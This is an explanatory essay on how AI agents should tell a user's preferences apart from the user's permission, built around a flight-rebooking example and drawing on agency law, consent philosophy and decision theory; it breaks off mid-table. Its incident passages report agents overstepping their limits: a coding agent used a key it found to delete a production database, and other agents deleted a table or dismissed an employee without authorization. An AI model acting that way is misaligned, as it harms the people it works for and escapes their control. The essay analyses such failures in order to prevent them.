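# Asking for a preference and asking for permission in AI agent design

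## Two reasons an agent stops to ask

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It can run commands, send email or pay a bill. Some agents stop partway through a task to ask the person a question, usually because they don't know what the person wants or lack permission for what they are about to do.

A small travel errand can involve both. A user writes, "Move my Friday flight to Saturday." The agent finds two Saturday flights with available seats, one in the morning and one in the evening. Changing to either adds a nonrefundable $60 charge. The agent is missing a preference because it cannot tell from the message which flight the user would rather take. It is also missing authorization to spend the $60, because the user hasn't mentioned money. A reply of "evening, please" does not give that authorization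 if the user doesn't know about the charge.

Agents stop for both reasons in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that Claude may need permission before deleting files, or may need to ask which database a new project should use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in the sessions studied, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped more often to offer a choice of approaches than to get approval for an action.

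### The terms

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but Anthropic uses it in practice to mean an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. A tool call is a single use of such a tool. The model writes the tool's name and inputs (for instance "change booking", with a booking reference and a new flight number). This is only text until the software around the model runs the operation and returns the result.

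The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, usually the user who typed the request. But an employee who asks a company's agent to rebook a work trip is spending the company's money, so the company may be the principal whose permission counts.

A preference is something the principal wants, or would want if asked. The user in the example may not have thought about mornings and evenings before being asked, but may then have a firm view. The preference counts as missing until someone tells the agent about it.

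Authorization is a grant, from someone entitled to give it, that covers the action the agent is about to take. Computer scientists often write such grants as conditional rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a policy language called AOPL, in which one basic form is "permitted(e) if cond", meaning that the agent may do e whenever the condition holds. Other rules allow exceptions ("normally permitted"), and obligations, which state what the agent must do, are separate. A rule for the flight might permit rebooking if the charge is at most $100. The rule would then cover rebooking at $60 but not at $160, so the name of the action does not show whether the agent has authorization.

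An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open the goal, the object, the method or the limits of a task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified if the request and its context together do not single out one intended sequence of actions. Context can therefore complete an instruction. If the user's calendar shows a lunch on Saturday in the city they are flying to, "Move my Friday flight to Saturday" points to the morning flight, but the lunch has no bearing on whether the agent may spend $60.

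Sometimes even the kind of result the user wants is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents cope with incomplete instructions, advises users to say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. "Move my flight" is a request for an applied change, but "Can you sort out my Friday flight?" might be a request for a list of options.

### Four combinations

A preference can be known or unknown, and authorization can be present or absent. Small changes to the user's message produce all four cases.

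| What the user writes | Preference | Authorization | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move my Friday flight to the Saturday evening one. Charges up to $100 are fine." | Known | Present | Nothing; it can make the change |
| "Move my Friday flight to Saturday. Charges up to $100 are fine." | Unknown | Present | The choice between morning and evening |
| "Move my Friday flight to the Saturday evening one." | Known | Absent | A grant that covers the $60 |
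| "Move my Friday flight to Saturday." | Unknown | Absent | Both the choice and the grant |

If a user approves charges up to $100 but does not name a flight, the agent has permission to book either flight, including the one the user would hate. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes the same distinction between permission and preference in the design of software checks. An authorization gate checks an action after an agent proposes it and before it takes effect. Passing the gate does not show that the action would do what the user wanted.

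An agent can know exactly what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, which deals with many people whose goals conflict. The agent may understand that a customer wants a refund, but if the customer's wishes alone determined what it could do, a dishonest customer could use it against the business or other customers.

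"Move my Friday flight to the Saturday evening one" gives the agent permission to change the flight, but it falls under absent authorization because the scope of that permission is in doubt. Scope means the actions, objects, amounts and period that a grant covers, and this one may not cover a charge the user has not seen. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a traveller pays for a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate and so loses $152. The paper's system requires the user to approve that loss separately. A more relaxed designer might treat a small charge as part of the instruction, and few users would object to $2.

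Permission also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. Wang and colleagues let users raise a price cap they set themselves, but not override a prohibition set by the business. If a traveller's employer forbids paid changes, the agent isn't authorized to make one even if the traveller says yes.

An agent can also ask for a preference without asking for permission. Suppose it has the original message, asks only "Morning or evening?", gets the answer "evening" and books. The question was sensible and the agent followed the answer, but nobody told it to spend the $60.

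### Facts the agent can look up

Sometimes an agent lacks facts rather than a preference or a permission. To change the booking, it needs the booking reference, the fare rules and perhaps a password for the airline's website. It can often find these without asking anyone.

*Improve plan mode prompt*, a revision of the planning instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tells the agent to treat "discoverable facts" and preferences differently. The agent should search for a fact first and ask only if the search leaves several plausible candidates, if it finds nothing and the agent still needs an identifier, or if the uncertainty is about what the user intends the product to be. It should raise preferences and trade-offs early, with a few options and a recommended default.

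Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use linguistics to reach a similar rule. Users make assumptions when they phrase a request, such as that exactly one reservation fits the name in "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent should check such an assumption with a read-only lookup if one can settle it, and otherwise ask the user. Some searches return only the first match, so they can't show whether there is a second. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing the agent can read distinguishes a case with one matching record from a case with two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both.

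An agent may still need to ask a question after a successful lookup. If the search shows two reservations for Sophia Silva, the database can't show which one the user meant. The same would happen to a user with two Friday flights. This ambiguity also affects permission. Under the American Law Institute's 1958 statement of agency law, which Zhao and colleagues quote, an agent who should realise that an instruction may have conflicting interpretations is ordinarily "not authorized to act". On that view, the user with two Friday bookings has not yet given permission to change either one.

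*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a somewhat different classification, with a specification gap (an input that the tool requires is missing), a verification gap (the agent cannot confirm the state of the world) and an authority gap (nobody has explicitly approved a binding or high-impact step). The authority gap is close to missing authorization, and the verification gap is a missing fact. The specification gap covers both facts and preferences, because it depends on which inputs the tool requires. In the paper's example, a user says "give Sarah a bonus", and the payroll tool needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. If the company employs only one Sarah, her identifier is in the staff directory, but somebody has to decide the amount.

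### Access without permission

Passwords belong with the facts, though people easily mistake them for permission. If the user has saved an airline password in the browser, the tool call will work, because the agent can log in and the airline will accept the change and take the $60. *Voice Agents (2026)*, a paper on agents that people operate by speaking, describes authorization as the property that turns a technically valid action into a permitted one. Likewise, it treats recognising a voice as evidence of who spoke, not as authorization for the agent to do anything.

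OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes two separate controls. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on a Claude model wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent was working on a routine task when it found a key in the code it was scanning. It used the key to delete the production database, and the backups were lost too. The agent could not infer from a working key that the company would allow the deletion.

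Permission without access is the less harmful problem. A user may approve the $60 and forget that the agent has no way to log in. The agent then needs a password, and asking for approval again would not help.

Looking things up can require permission too. An agent that searches the user's email for the booking reference needs permission to read the email. *AM-Bench* warns users not to rely on an agent to infer such boundaries from the goal, and distinguishes permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records or modify the system they came from. The advice to search before asking therefore applies only to sources the agent is allowed to read.

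### From replying to acting

Chatbots face the same gaps with less at risk. If a chatbot recommends the wrong Saturday flight, the user can ignore it, but an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the money. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that agents' mistakes are often hard to reverse and that they accumulate, since each step builds on the last. An agent that guessed "evening" might then book an airport taxi and cancel a dinner. It may also do all this without telling the user, who would have no record that it guessed.

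Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, includes two relevant failures in its catalogue. In one, an agent misread a user's request to "get rid of" a specific record and deleted the whole database table. In the other, someone asked a human resources agent only for advice about an employee's poor performance, and it dismissed the employee, a decision nobody had authorized it to make.

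In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure relies on Claude's classification of individual calls, about half of them in software engineering, and doesn't measure how much damage an irreversible call can do. Still, an agent that asked before every step would mostly ask about actions the user could undo.

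Designers therefore have to decide whether an agent should handle preference questions and permission requests differently. Both interrupt the user, and one message could cover both: "Morning or evening flight? Either costs $60, non-refundable." Both may only be ways of finding out what the user wants, since a user who wants the evening flight at that price will presumably agree to pay for it. Or permission may be something the user gives, which the agent cannot obtain by working out what the user would like.

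Designers also have to decide whether an agent may ever supply the missing answer itself. OpenAI's models should fill in details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling side effects, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's account of the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI revised that document in October 2026, partly because models now take more consequential actions and need judgment where their instructions run out, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised text, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also says a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An agent that has booked ten evening flights for the same person, each with a change fee, could predict the answers to both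 of its questions with some confidence. That record might justify choosing the evening flight without justifying spending the $60.

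## Why knowing what someone wants differs from having their permission

Past bookings may let an agent predict a user's choice of flight and their approval of spending $60 equally well. The main argument for treating the two differently is that the user's answers have different effects. "I'd rather fly in the evening" reports a fact about the user. The report can be false, since someone who has misread the timetable may say "evening" but really prefer the morning. A friend could already have known the fact, and the agent could have guessed it. "You can spend the $60" changes what the agent is allowed to do rather than reporting a fact, because the agent may not spend the money until the user says so.

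Philosophers call the ability to make such a change a normative power. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Normative Powers (revised)* (2019), analyses it as the ability to change a normative condition, roughly what someone must do, may do or has a right to. *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010) treats promising as a normative power to create practical requirements at will. Normative powers differ from powers such as cooking. Parmigiani (2020), in *Los intereses “permisivos” y el poder (moral) del consentimiento*, points out that anyone can cook whatever other people say, but nobody can consent to anything unless others recognise their authority to do so.

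According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a set of notes on a personal website, Raz counts any behaviour as consent if the person acts in the belief that it will change someone else's normative situation, even if they act for another purpose. A visitor who has read that everyone entering a park must follow its rules consents to them by walking in, even if only to enjoy the trees. Without that belief there is no consent, so a user who says "evening, please" about the flight has not consented to a charge they have never heard of, even if they would have gladly paid it, because they do not believe that their words free the agent to spend anything.

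David Owens, in his 2012 book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, asks why people would want the power to give permission. Taylor (2013), in a review also titled *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, explains that people have an interest in what others do, such as whether a neighbour takes their car. Owens thinks they also have "normative interests", which concern what it is appropriate for others to do or feel. One of these, the permissive interest, is an interest in being able to decide, by saying so, what counts as a wrong. The car's owner wants their word to decide whether the neighbour is borrowing the car or stealing it. Owens similarly distinguishes telling someone what you want from making a request. As Bennett (2015) reads him in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, telling someone what you want gives them a reason to weigh with their other reasons, while a request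 asks them to set some of those other reasons aside.

The wording of a message does not determine whether the user has stated a preference, given an instruction or given permission. "I want you to book the evening one" is worded as a report of what the user wants, but any sensible agent would take it as an instruction. "Evening, please", in reply to a message that mentions the $60 charge, both states a preference and permits the charge.

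### Three tests

A stated preference and permission differ in what could replace them, who could give them, and what happens when the user takes them back.

An agent that could perfectly predict the user's answers would not need to ask "Morning or evening?", because that question only serves to find out which the user prefers. It could also predict that the user would say yes to the $60, but the user still wouldn't have said yes. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch mentions a case from Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. Taking it can still be wrong even if you are certain the colleague would say yes. Predicting a no is more useful, because the agent can then drop the idea without asking.

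Information about a user's preference can come from almost any source, as long as it is right. The agent could learn that the user dislikes early mornings from a partner, an assistant or a calendar. But even a partner who knows for certain that the user would pay the $60 may have no authority over the user's card. Parmigiani notes that nobody can consent to the taking of property that isn't theirs. Conversely, an employer can approve the charge for a work trip without knowing which flight the traveller would like.

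Withdrawing permission also differs from changing a stated preference. If the user says "evening" and an hour later "no, morning", the agent has two pieces of evidence about the user's taste and may reasonably wonder which to believe, especially if this user always changes back. If the user says "don't spend the money after all", the agent no longer has permission to buy the flight, even if it has excellent grounds for thinking that the user still wants it and will be sorry tomorrow. Agency law, the law of people who act for others, has the same rule. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A booking made before then remains authorized. A mistaken report of a preference has no such cut-off, because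 discovering the mistake shows that the agent misunderstood the user from the start.

Some users want to choose their flight themselves and would mind if the agent chose for them, even correctly. A user who writes "send me the Saturday options" has kept that decision. If the agent correctly predicts that the user will prefer the evening flight and books it, it has still made a decision that the user hadn't left to it.

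### Consent that someone would have given

A predicted yes is a form of what philosophers call hypothetical consent, which a person did not give but would have given under certain conditions. The idea has a long history in political philosophy. John Rawls defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an imagined fair situation. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one. Enoch finds the same thought behind most doubts about hypothetical consent, namely that a power, such as the power to consent, has its normal effect only if someone exercises it.

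Enoch sets out a second objection. An unconscious patient arrives at a hospital and needs a blood transfusion. It seems permissible to give it because she would consent if she were awake. But she would consent because she wants to live and there are people and projects she cares about. If her hypothetical consent justifies the transfusion, and these reasons account for that consent, then the reasons justify the transfusion by themselves and the consent is unnecessary. An agent could likewise argue that, because the user would approve the $60 charge in order to get to a lunch, the lunch justifies the charge and permission is unnecessary.

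Enoch accepts most of the steps and rejects the last. The doctor does not have to know why the patient would say yes. The patient might agree out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion would be equally permissible in each case. The yes is common to all these cases, so it may explain more than any single reason behind it. Enoch compares this to chemistry, where several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but its solubility may still best explain what it does in an organism.

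That reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Enoch argues that whether it does depends on why actual consent was important in the case at hand, and he distinguishes two concerns. The first, which he calls nonalienation, is about letting people live by the commitments central to who they are. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the second, who may regard his fear as something to overcome. Treating the first is at least more troubling, because her refusal is part of how she sees herself. Neither patient has said anything, so the difference must come from what they would have said and how deeply they would have meant it.

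The second concern is sovereignty, or who has the last say. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salting his dinner doesn't involve his deepest commitments, but it is his dinner, so if he insists, the decision is his even if he would have chosen differently in a wiser state of mind. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty.

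A $60 change fee is much more like the salt case than the transfusion case, because hardly anyone has a deep commitment about change fees. The agent asks because the money is the user's to spend. So on Enoch's account, a predicted yes counts for little in routine purchases, where relying on it would be most convenient. A predicted refusal can count for more, as when a user who keeps the Sabbath writes, "Book me home any time this weekend." A flight at noon on Saturday would fit that request, but an agent that knows about the user's religion should still not book it.

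Enoch allows that hypothetical consent may make an act less wrong without making it right. A user has less to complain about if the agent spent $60 they would have approved than if it spent $60 they would have refused. People seldom demand actual consent for very slight acts, such as touching a sleeping passenger's arm to wake them at the last stop. Enoch suggests that the passenger's likely consent may be only evidence that the touch is harmless. A $2 charge might also be slight enough to treat this way.

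He also discusses a composer who has apparently made a mistake in a score. Correcting it can respect her sovereignty because it produces what she was trying to write. An agent does much the same when it fixes a misspelt passenger name. But if the composer insists that the note is right, an editor who changes it anyway is not respecting her decision, even if the editor claims to serve her deeper aims.

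### When the person cannot answer

Medicine has the most developed proposals for predicting what people would choose. Doctors must often treat patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide, and they usually turn to a relative. But a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people speaking for a patient predicted the patient's treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical tool that would use the treatment preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what an incapacitated patient wants.

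Critics of the tool object that it would treat a patient as a typical member of a group. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that it relies on "naked statistical evidence", a legal theory term for evidence about a class of people with no particular connection to the individual. Most people of a woman's age may refuse a ventilator, but that has nothing to do with her reasons for wanting or refusing one. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed training a language model on material specific to the patient, such as their own writing and medical records.

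The personal version addresses the complaint about groups but has its own problems. Years of email about work and dinner may reveal little about how someone would feel about living with severe brain damage, and may express values the person has since given up. Training the model also requires private material that the patient may never have agreed to share for this purpose. If the model writes like the patient, the family could mistake its output for the patient's own decision.

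Even with a flawless predictor, someone would have to decide what it should predict. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, faced with death, would give in and ask for a transfusion. A tool that predicts the patient's answer would recommend the transfusion, while one that predicts what follows from the patient's deepest commitments would recommend against it. Enoch says he doesn't know which is right if the patient is unconscious. If the patient is awake and asks for the transfusion, he thinks the doctors clearly should give it.

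His two concerns help explain why prediction is easier to accept in these cases than in the case of the flight. An unconscious patient is not making a decision that anyone could override, so Enoch thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way. The concern for the patient's commitments remains, and an accurate prediction can help with that. Someone also has to decide, because withholding treatment is a decision too, and the alternative to the software's guess is often a relative's guess. The software can also be limited to informing the relative or doctor who has legal authority to decide, so that the permission still comes from that person or from the law.

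A user who is slow to reply is not incapacitated. The traveller with the $60 charge can usually answer within minutes, and leaving the booking alone until then does little harm. Some cases fall between this and incapacity. Enoch describes a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge who shares no language with the only bystander. The bystander may be justified in holding the person back, even if they protest, because there is no time to explain. An agent is in a somewhat similar position if an airline cancels a connection while the user is in the air and the last seat on the next flight is about to go. But flight cancellations, unlike most comas, are foreseeable, so a designer can have the agent ask in advance how much it may spend if one happens.

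### Whether permission is only another preference

Someone could accept all of these cases and still deny that permission is separate from preference. People have preferences about how things happen and who decides, as well as about outcomes. On this view, a user who permits the $60 charge simply prefers that the agent make it. The absent colleague is not a counterexample, because he wants to lend the book but also wants people to ask first. Anyone who could predict all of his preferences would leave the book on the shelf. Assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine serves a human goal that it has to learn, formalize this view.

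Owens replies with cases in which what a person permits differs from what they want. In one, which Parmigiani retells, a host invites people to a party as a formality, hoping they won't come. The guests still have permission to come. In another, the host would love a friend called Kate to be there, but the host's partner can't stand her. The host tells Kate that she would be very welcome but that the invitation has to come from the partner. If Kate turns up without an invitation, she wrongs the host, even though the host wanted her there.

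Parmigiani is not persuaded, because it is easy to find other things the host wants. The host wants to avoid offending the partner, and perhaps to save the relationship or the summer holiday, and Kate's arrival puts all of that at risk. Parmigiani seems right about Kate. Overall, the host prefers that she stay away until the partner invites her, and a full enough list of the host's preferences would include this.

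The example of the unwelcome guests is harder to deal with this way. As Parmigiani says, their host may want to please them, but doing so requires leaving them free to come, so the host wants them to have permission and hopes they won't use it. A theory that defines permission in terms of preferences would have to include this preference for the guests to have permission, which would make the definition circular. Wanting them to have permission also doesn't give it to them. If two hosts have identical wishes but one mails the invitations and the other forgets, only the first has given up the right to demand that the guests explain why they are there.

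Preferences explain why people grant permission, but having a preference is not the same as granting permission. Parmigiani's position is compatible with this distinction. He argues that consent would be pointless to the person giving it without some personal reason for giving it, but that the person receiving it may often ignore those reasons. When a user gives an AI agent permission, the agent is in the recipient's position.

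An agent may have permission to do something the user doesn't want, and it may also know of something the user wants but hasn't authorized. If a user approves charges up to $100 without naming a flight, and the agent books one they dislike, they can complain that it used poor judgment but not that it exceeded its permission. Another user would be delighted with a $400 upgrade but has never mentioned one. If the agent buys it, the user will be happy, but the agent will have spent the money without permission.

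Owens would call the upgrade a bare wronging, a wrong that goes against nobody's interests. Taylor illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an unreliable friend promises to repay a loan and the lender never expects to see the money. The promise seems to bind the friend even if repayment would leave the lender no better off. Readers who find such cases convincing will think the upgrade is also a wrong. Others will think a wrong that harms nobody is hardly worth interrupting someone to prevent.

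Taylor offers an explanation that doesn't require Owens's normative interests. People follow many social practices partly because others do, so they must be able to see whether others are complying. The resulting obligations therefore apply to visible conduct and can't be adjusted to every unusual circumstance, so they sometimes forbid a harmless act even though the practice as a whole serves people well. The same reasoning supports a rule that agents must have permission to spend. A user can check a record of what they approved, but has no practical way to check how confident the agent was that they would have approved. The rule will block a few welcome upgrades, but that alone is not a reason to abandon it.

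### What an instruction permits under agency law

Agency law, which has long dealt with agents who act on incomplete instructions, defines permission partly by what the agent believes the principal wants. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the subject for US courts, an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that "the principal wishes the agent so to act".

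Section 2.02 goes further, according to Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text for law students. It lets an agent do what the principal has designated or implied, and also take actions that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. The casebook calls authority for what the principal expressly directed "express authority" and authority for the necessary or incidental acts "implied authority", and both are actual authority. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf even if nobody mentioned it, but selling a house along the way would not be incidental to the delivery.

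Cases involving contracts are harder. In the casebook's example, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. The seller, who turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, has slipped in a clause requiring arbitration of any claims about the bullying Paul suffered there. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. The casebook compares this to a real decision, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a court held that a tax and estate planning attorney lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

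A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in a 2018 case about roofing shingles. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the court held that terms printed on the packaging, including an arbitration clause, bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered and opened the shingles. It cited a comment on section 2.02 about inferring what else a principal wishes from their wish for something to be done. The cases differ because buying shingles involves accepting the seller's terms, while planning someone's estate does not involve giving up their right to sue a hospital.

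A change fee might well be like the fuel. If every Saturday flight carries a $60 charge, nobody can carry out the instruction "Move my Friday flight to Saturday" without paying it, and a court might find that a human travel agent had implied authority to do so. Under Section 2.02, the answer depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal, given the circumstances the agent knows about and its duty to the principal. The fee looks less incidental if one of the Saturday flights has no change fee, or if the user complained about a similar fee last month. The Restatement's rules concern persons, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. Still, a designer who requires an agent to get separate approval for the $60 may be setting a stricter standard than the law sets for people.

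This partly supports the view that permission comes down to preference, but only once a principal has granted something. Section 3.01 requires a manifestation from the principal to the agent, meaning words or conduct that express assent. Suppose an agent has access to a user's calendar and correctly infers that the user would like to fly on Saturday instead of Friday. Without any instruction, it has no authority to change the booking. Once a grant exists, inferred wishes can widen or narrow it. Parmigiani describes a man who agrees to water his neighbour's garden and has good reason to know that the neighbour prefers pump water to tank water. If he uses the tank, he seems to have exceeded the neighbour's consent, although the neighbour never mentioned the tank.

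In one situation, the Restatement requires more than a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes. An agent may not ordinarily profit from its position at the principal's expense, for example by taking a commission for steering a traveller towards one airline. Section 8.06 allows this if the principal consents, provided the agent has dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. An agent that only predicts the user's consent hasn't disclosed those facts, so it doesn't meet this condition, even if the user loves evening flights and might not have minded the commission.

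The law does let a prediction about the principal's wishes end an agent's authority. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer assent. Suppose the user approves spending the $60 to get to Saturday's lunch, but a message arrives cancelling the lunch before the agent has booked. The user has not withdrawn the approval, but the agent should no longer rely on it.

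## How an agent can calculate whether a preference question is worth asking

Suppose the user has approved charges up to $100, so the agent may book either Saturday flight and only has to choose between them. A guess may be wrong, but asking interrupts the user and delays the booking. To compare the two options, the agent can use a quantity from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. This quantity, the value of information, is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting on its best guess.

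### The calculation

The agent needs a probability for each thing the user might want, and a value for each action under each of those possibilities. From these it can work out the expected value of an action, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It finds the action with the highest expected value now. Then it does the same for each reply the user might give, and averages the results according to how likely each reply is. The value of the question is the difference:

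Value of information = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ EV(a | r) − maxₐ EV(a)

Here r is a possible reply, P(r) is its probability, a is an action, and EV(a | r) is the expected value of that action after the agent hears r. The agent should ask if the value of information is greater than the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the user prefers the morning flight to the evening one. Booking the flight the user prefers is worth 100 points, and booking the other is worth 40. Without asking, the morning flight has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 points and the evening flight has 58, so the agent's best guess is the morning. If the user always answers correctly, asking always leads to the right flight, which is worth 100 points. The question is therefore worth 100 − 82 = 18 points.

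If the user could switch flights cheaply afterwards, a mismatch might be worth 90 instead of 40. Guessing would then yield 97, and the question would be worth only 3. When there are two options and the answer is reliable, the question's value is the chance of a wrong guess times the points lost by guessing wrong, which is 0.3 × 60 = 18 in the original case and 0.3 × 10 = 3 in this one. If an interruption subtracts 5 points, the agent should ask in the original case and guess when switching is cheap.

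Users' answers are not always correct. If users name the flight they prefer nine times in ten, the question is worth 12 points instead of 18. If they do so only seven times in ten, it is worth nothing, because the agent already guesses correctly that often.

Neither 18 nor 3 can be used to determine whether the agent may spend the $60. Both flights include that charge, so it lowers both sides of the subtraction equally and doesn't change the result. If the agent is going to book one of them, "Morning or evening?" would be worth 18 points even if the charge were $600.

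A missing authorization does reduce the burden of asking a preference question, though. If the user had not approved any charges, the agent would have to stop for permission anyway. Adding "Morning or evening?" to that message would take the user a few more seconds, so even a question worth 3 points would probably be worth including.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the use of this reasoning in LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted help, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

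Suppose, using invented numbers, that filling in the appointment is worth 100 if the user wants help and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 20 if the user wants help and 100 if not. Asking is worth 90 in the first case and 80 in the second, since it is a small nuisance either way. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value is 100p for acting, 100 − 80p for doing nothing, and 80 + 10p for asking. The program should do nothing when p is below about 0.22, ask when p is between 0.22 and 0.89, and act when p is above 0.89. If the user is so busy that asking is worth 30 less in either case, the middle range disappears and the program should never ask.

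LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. It also delayed its offers of help, because Horvitz found that people needed more time with longer messages before they were ready to accept help. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing a day. An agent could similarly limit the harm from a wrong guess by holding a seat for a few hours, if the airline allows it.

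Above the upper threshold, LookOut acted without asking. That does little harm when the action is opening a calendar. A designer who applied the same rule to the $60 would be treating the agent's confidence that the user would agree as the user's agreement.

### Choosing a series of questions

Some decisions depend on more preferences than a person will answer questions about. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) examines one such decision, the choice of prenatal tests. Two tests could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both increased the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one increased it more. Whether a test was worth having depended heavily on how a woman regarded each possible outcome, and the model included 108 outcomes.

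Their program uses other women's answers to estimate the probabilities of what a new patient might value. It repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and updates the probabilities after each reply. The questions are "standard gambles", which ask whether the person would prefer a particular outcome for sure or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. The program stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation without asking more questions is below a set limit. In the flight example, that expected loss is 18 points before any question and zero after a reliable answer.

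Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on values that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two limits, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. The stricter limit required 5.9 to 9 questions on average and reduced the worst loss to 0.087. The results show that a program can use statistics about other people to decide what to ask someone, and still leave the answer to that person. Because the test replayed recorded values, it couldn't measure how patients would have coped with the interview.

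The program considers one question at a time, which can make it stop asking too soon. Suppose a direct flight is worth 70 points to the user. Another flight has a long stopover and is worth 100 points if the user wants to see the stopover city and has no checked bags, but 20 otherwise. Each condition has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. The stopover flight has an expected value of 40, which rises to 60 if the user says they want to see the city. That is still below 70, so the answer would not change the booking and the question seems worthless. The question about bags seems worthless for the same reason. But if the agent asks both questions, there is a one in four chance it will learn that the stopover flight is better by 30 points, so together the questions are worth 7.5 points.

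Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, deals with this by planning the whole series. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a sequence of decisions in which the decision maker cannot directly observe something that matters. Here that is the user's utility function, meaning the value the user places on each outcome. At every point the agent either makes its final decision or asks another question. Leaving out a factor that discounts later rewards, the value V of the agent's current beliefs B is the larger of:

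- the expected value of the best decision it could make now, maxₐ EV(a | B)
- the value of asking the best next question q and continuing, max over q of [Σᵣ P(r | q, B) × V(B after r) − cost(q)]

In the stopover example, suppose each question subtracts 3 points. The agent asks about the city first and asks about bags only if the user is interested, so it expects to lose 4.5 points by asking questions and gain 7.5 from the answers.

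Exact solutions are impractical because there are infinitely many possible utility functions, so Boutilier uses approximate ones. The computer can do most of this work before the conversation starts, so it can respond quickly during it. The model assumes that the user's utility function stays the same throughout, so it does not cover people who form a preference only when asked.

### Choosing without probabilities

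Sometimes an agent has no sound basis for a figure like 0.7. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use a method that needs only a set of possible utility functions, with no probabilities attached. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action for that user:

Regret(a, u) = max over b of EV(b, u) − EV(a, u)

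Here u is one possible utility function and b ranges over all available actions. The maximum regret of an action is its largest regret under any utility function in the set. The agent picks the action whose maximum regret is smallest, which is why the method is called minimax regret.

Suppose the airline adds a midday flight that the user would find tolerable in either case, worth 75 points.

| Flight | Worth if the user prefers mornings | Worth if the user prefers evenings | Maximum regret | Expected value if P(morning) = 0.7 |
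|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 100 | 40 | 60 | 82 |
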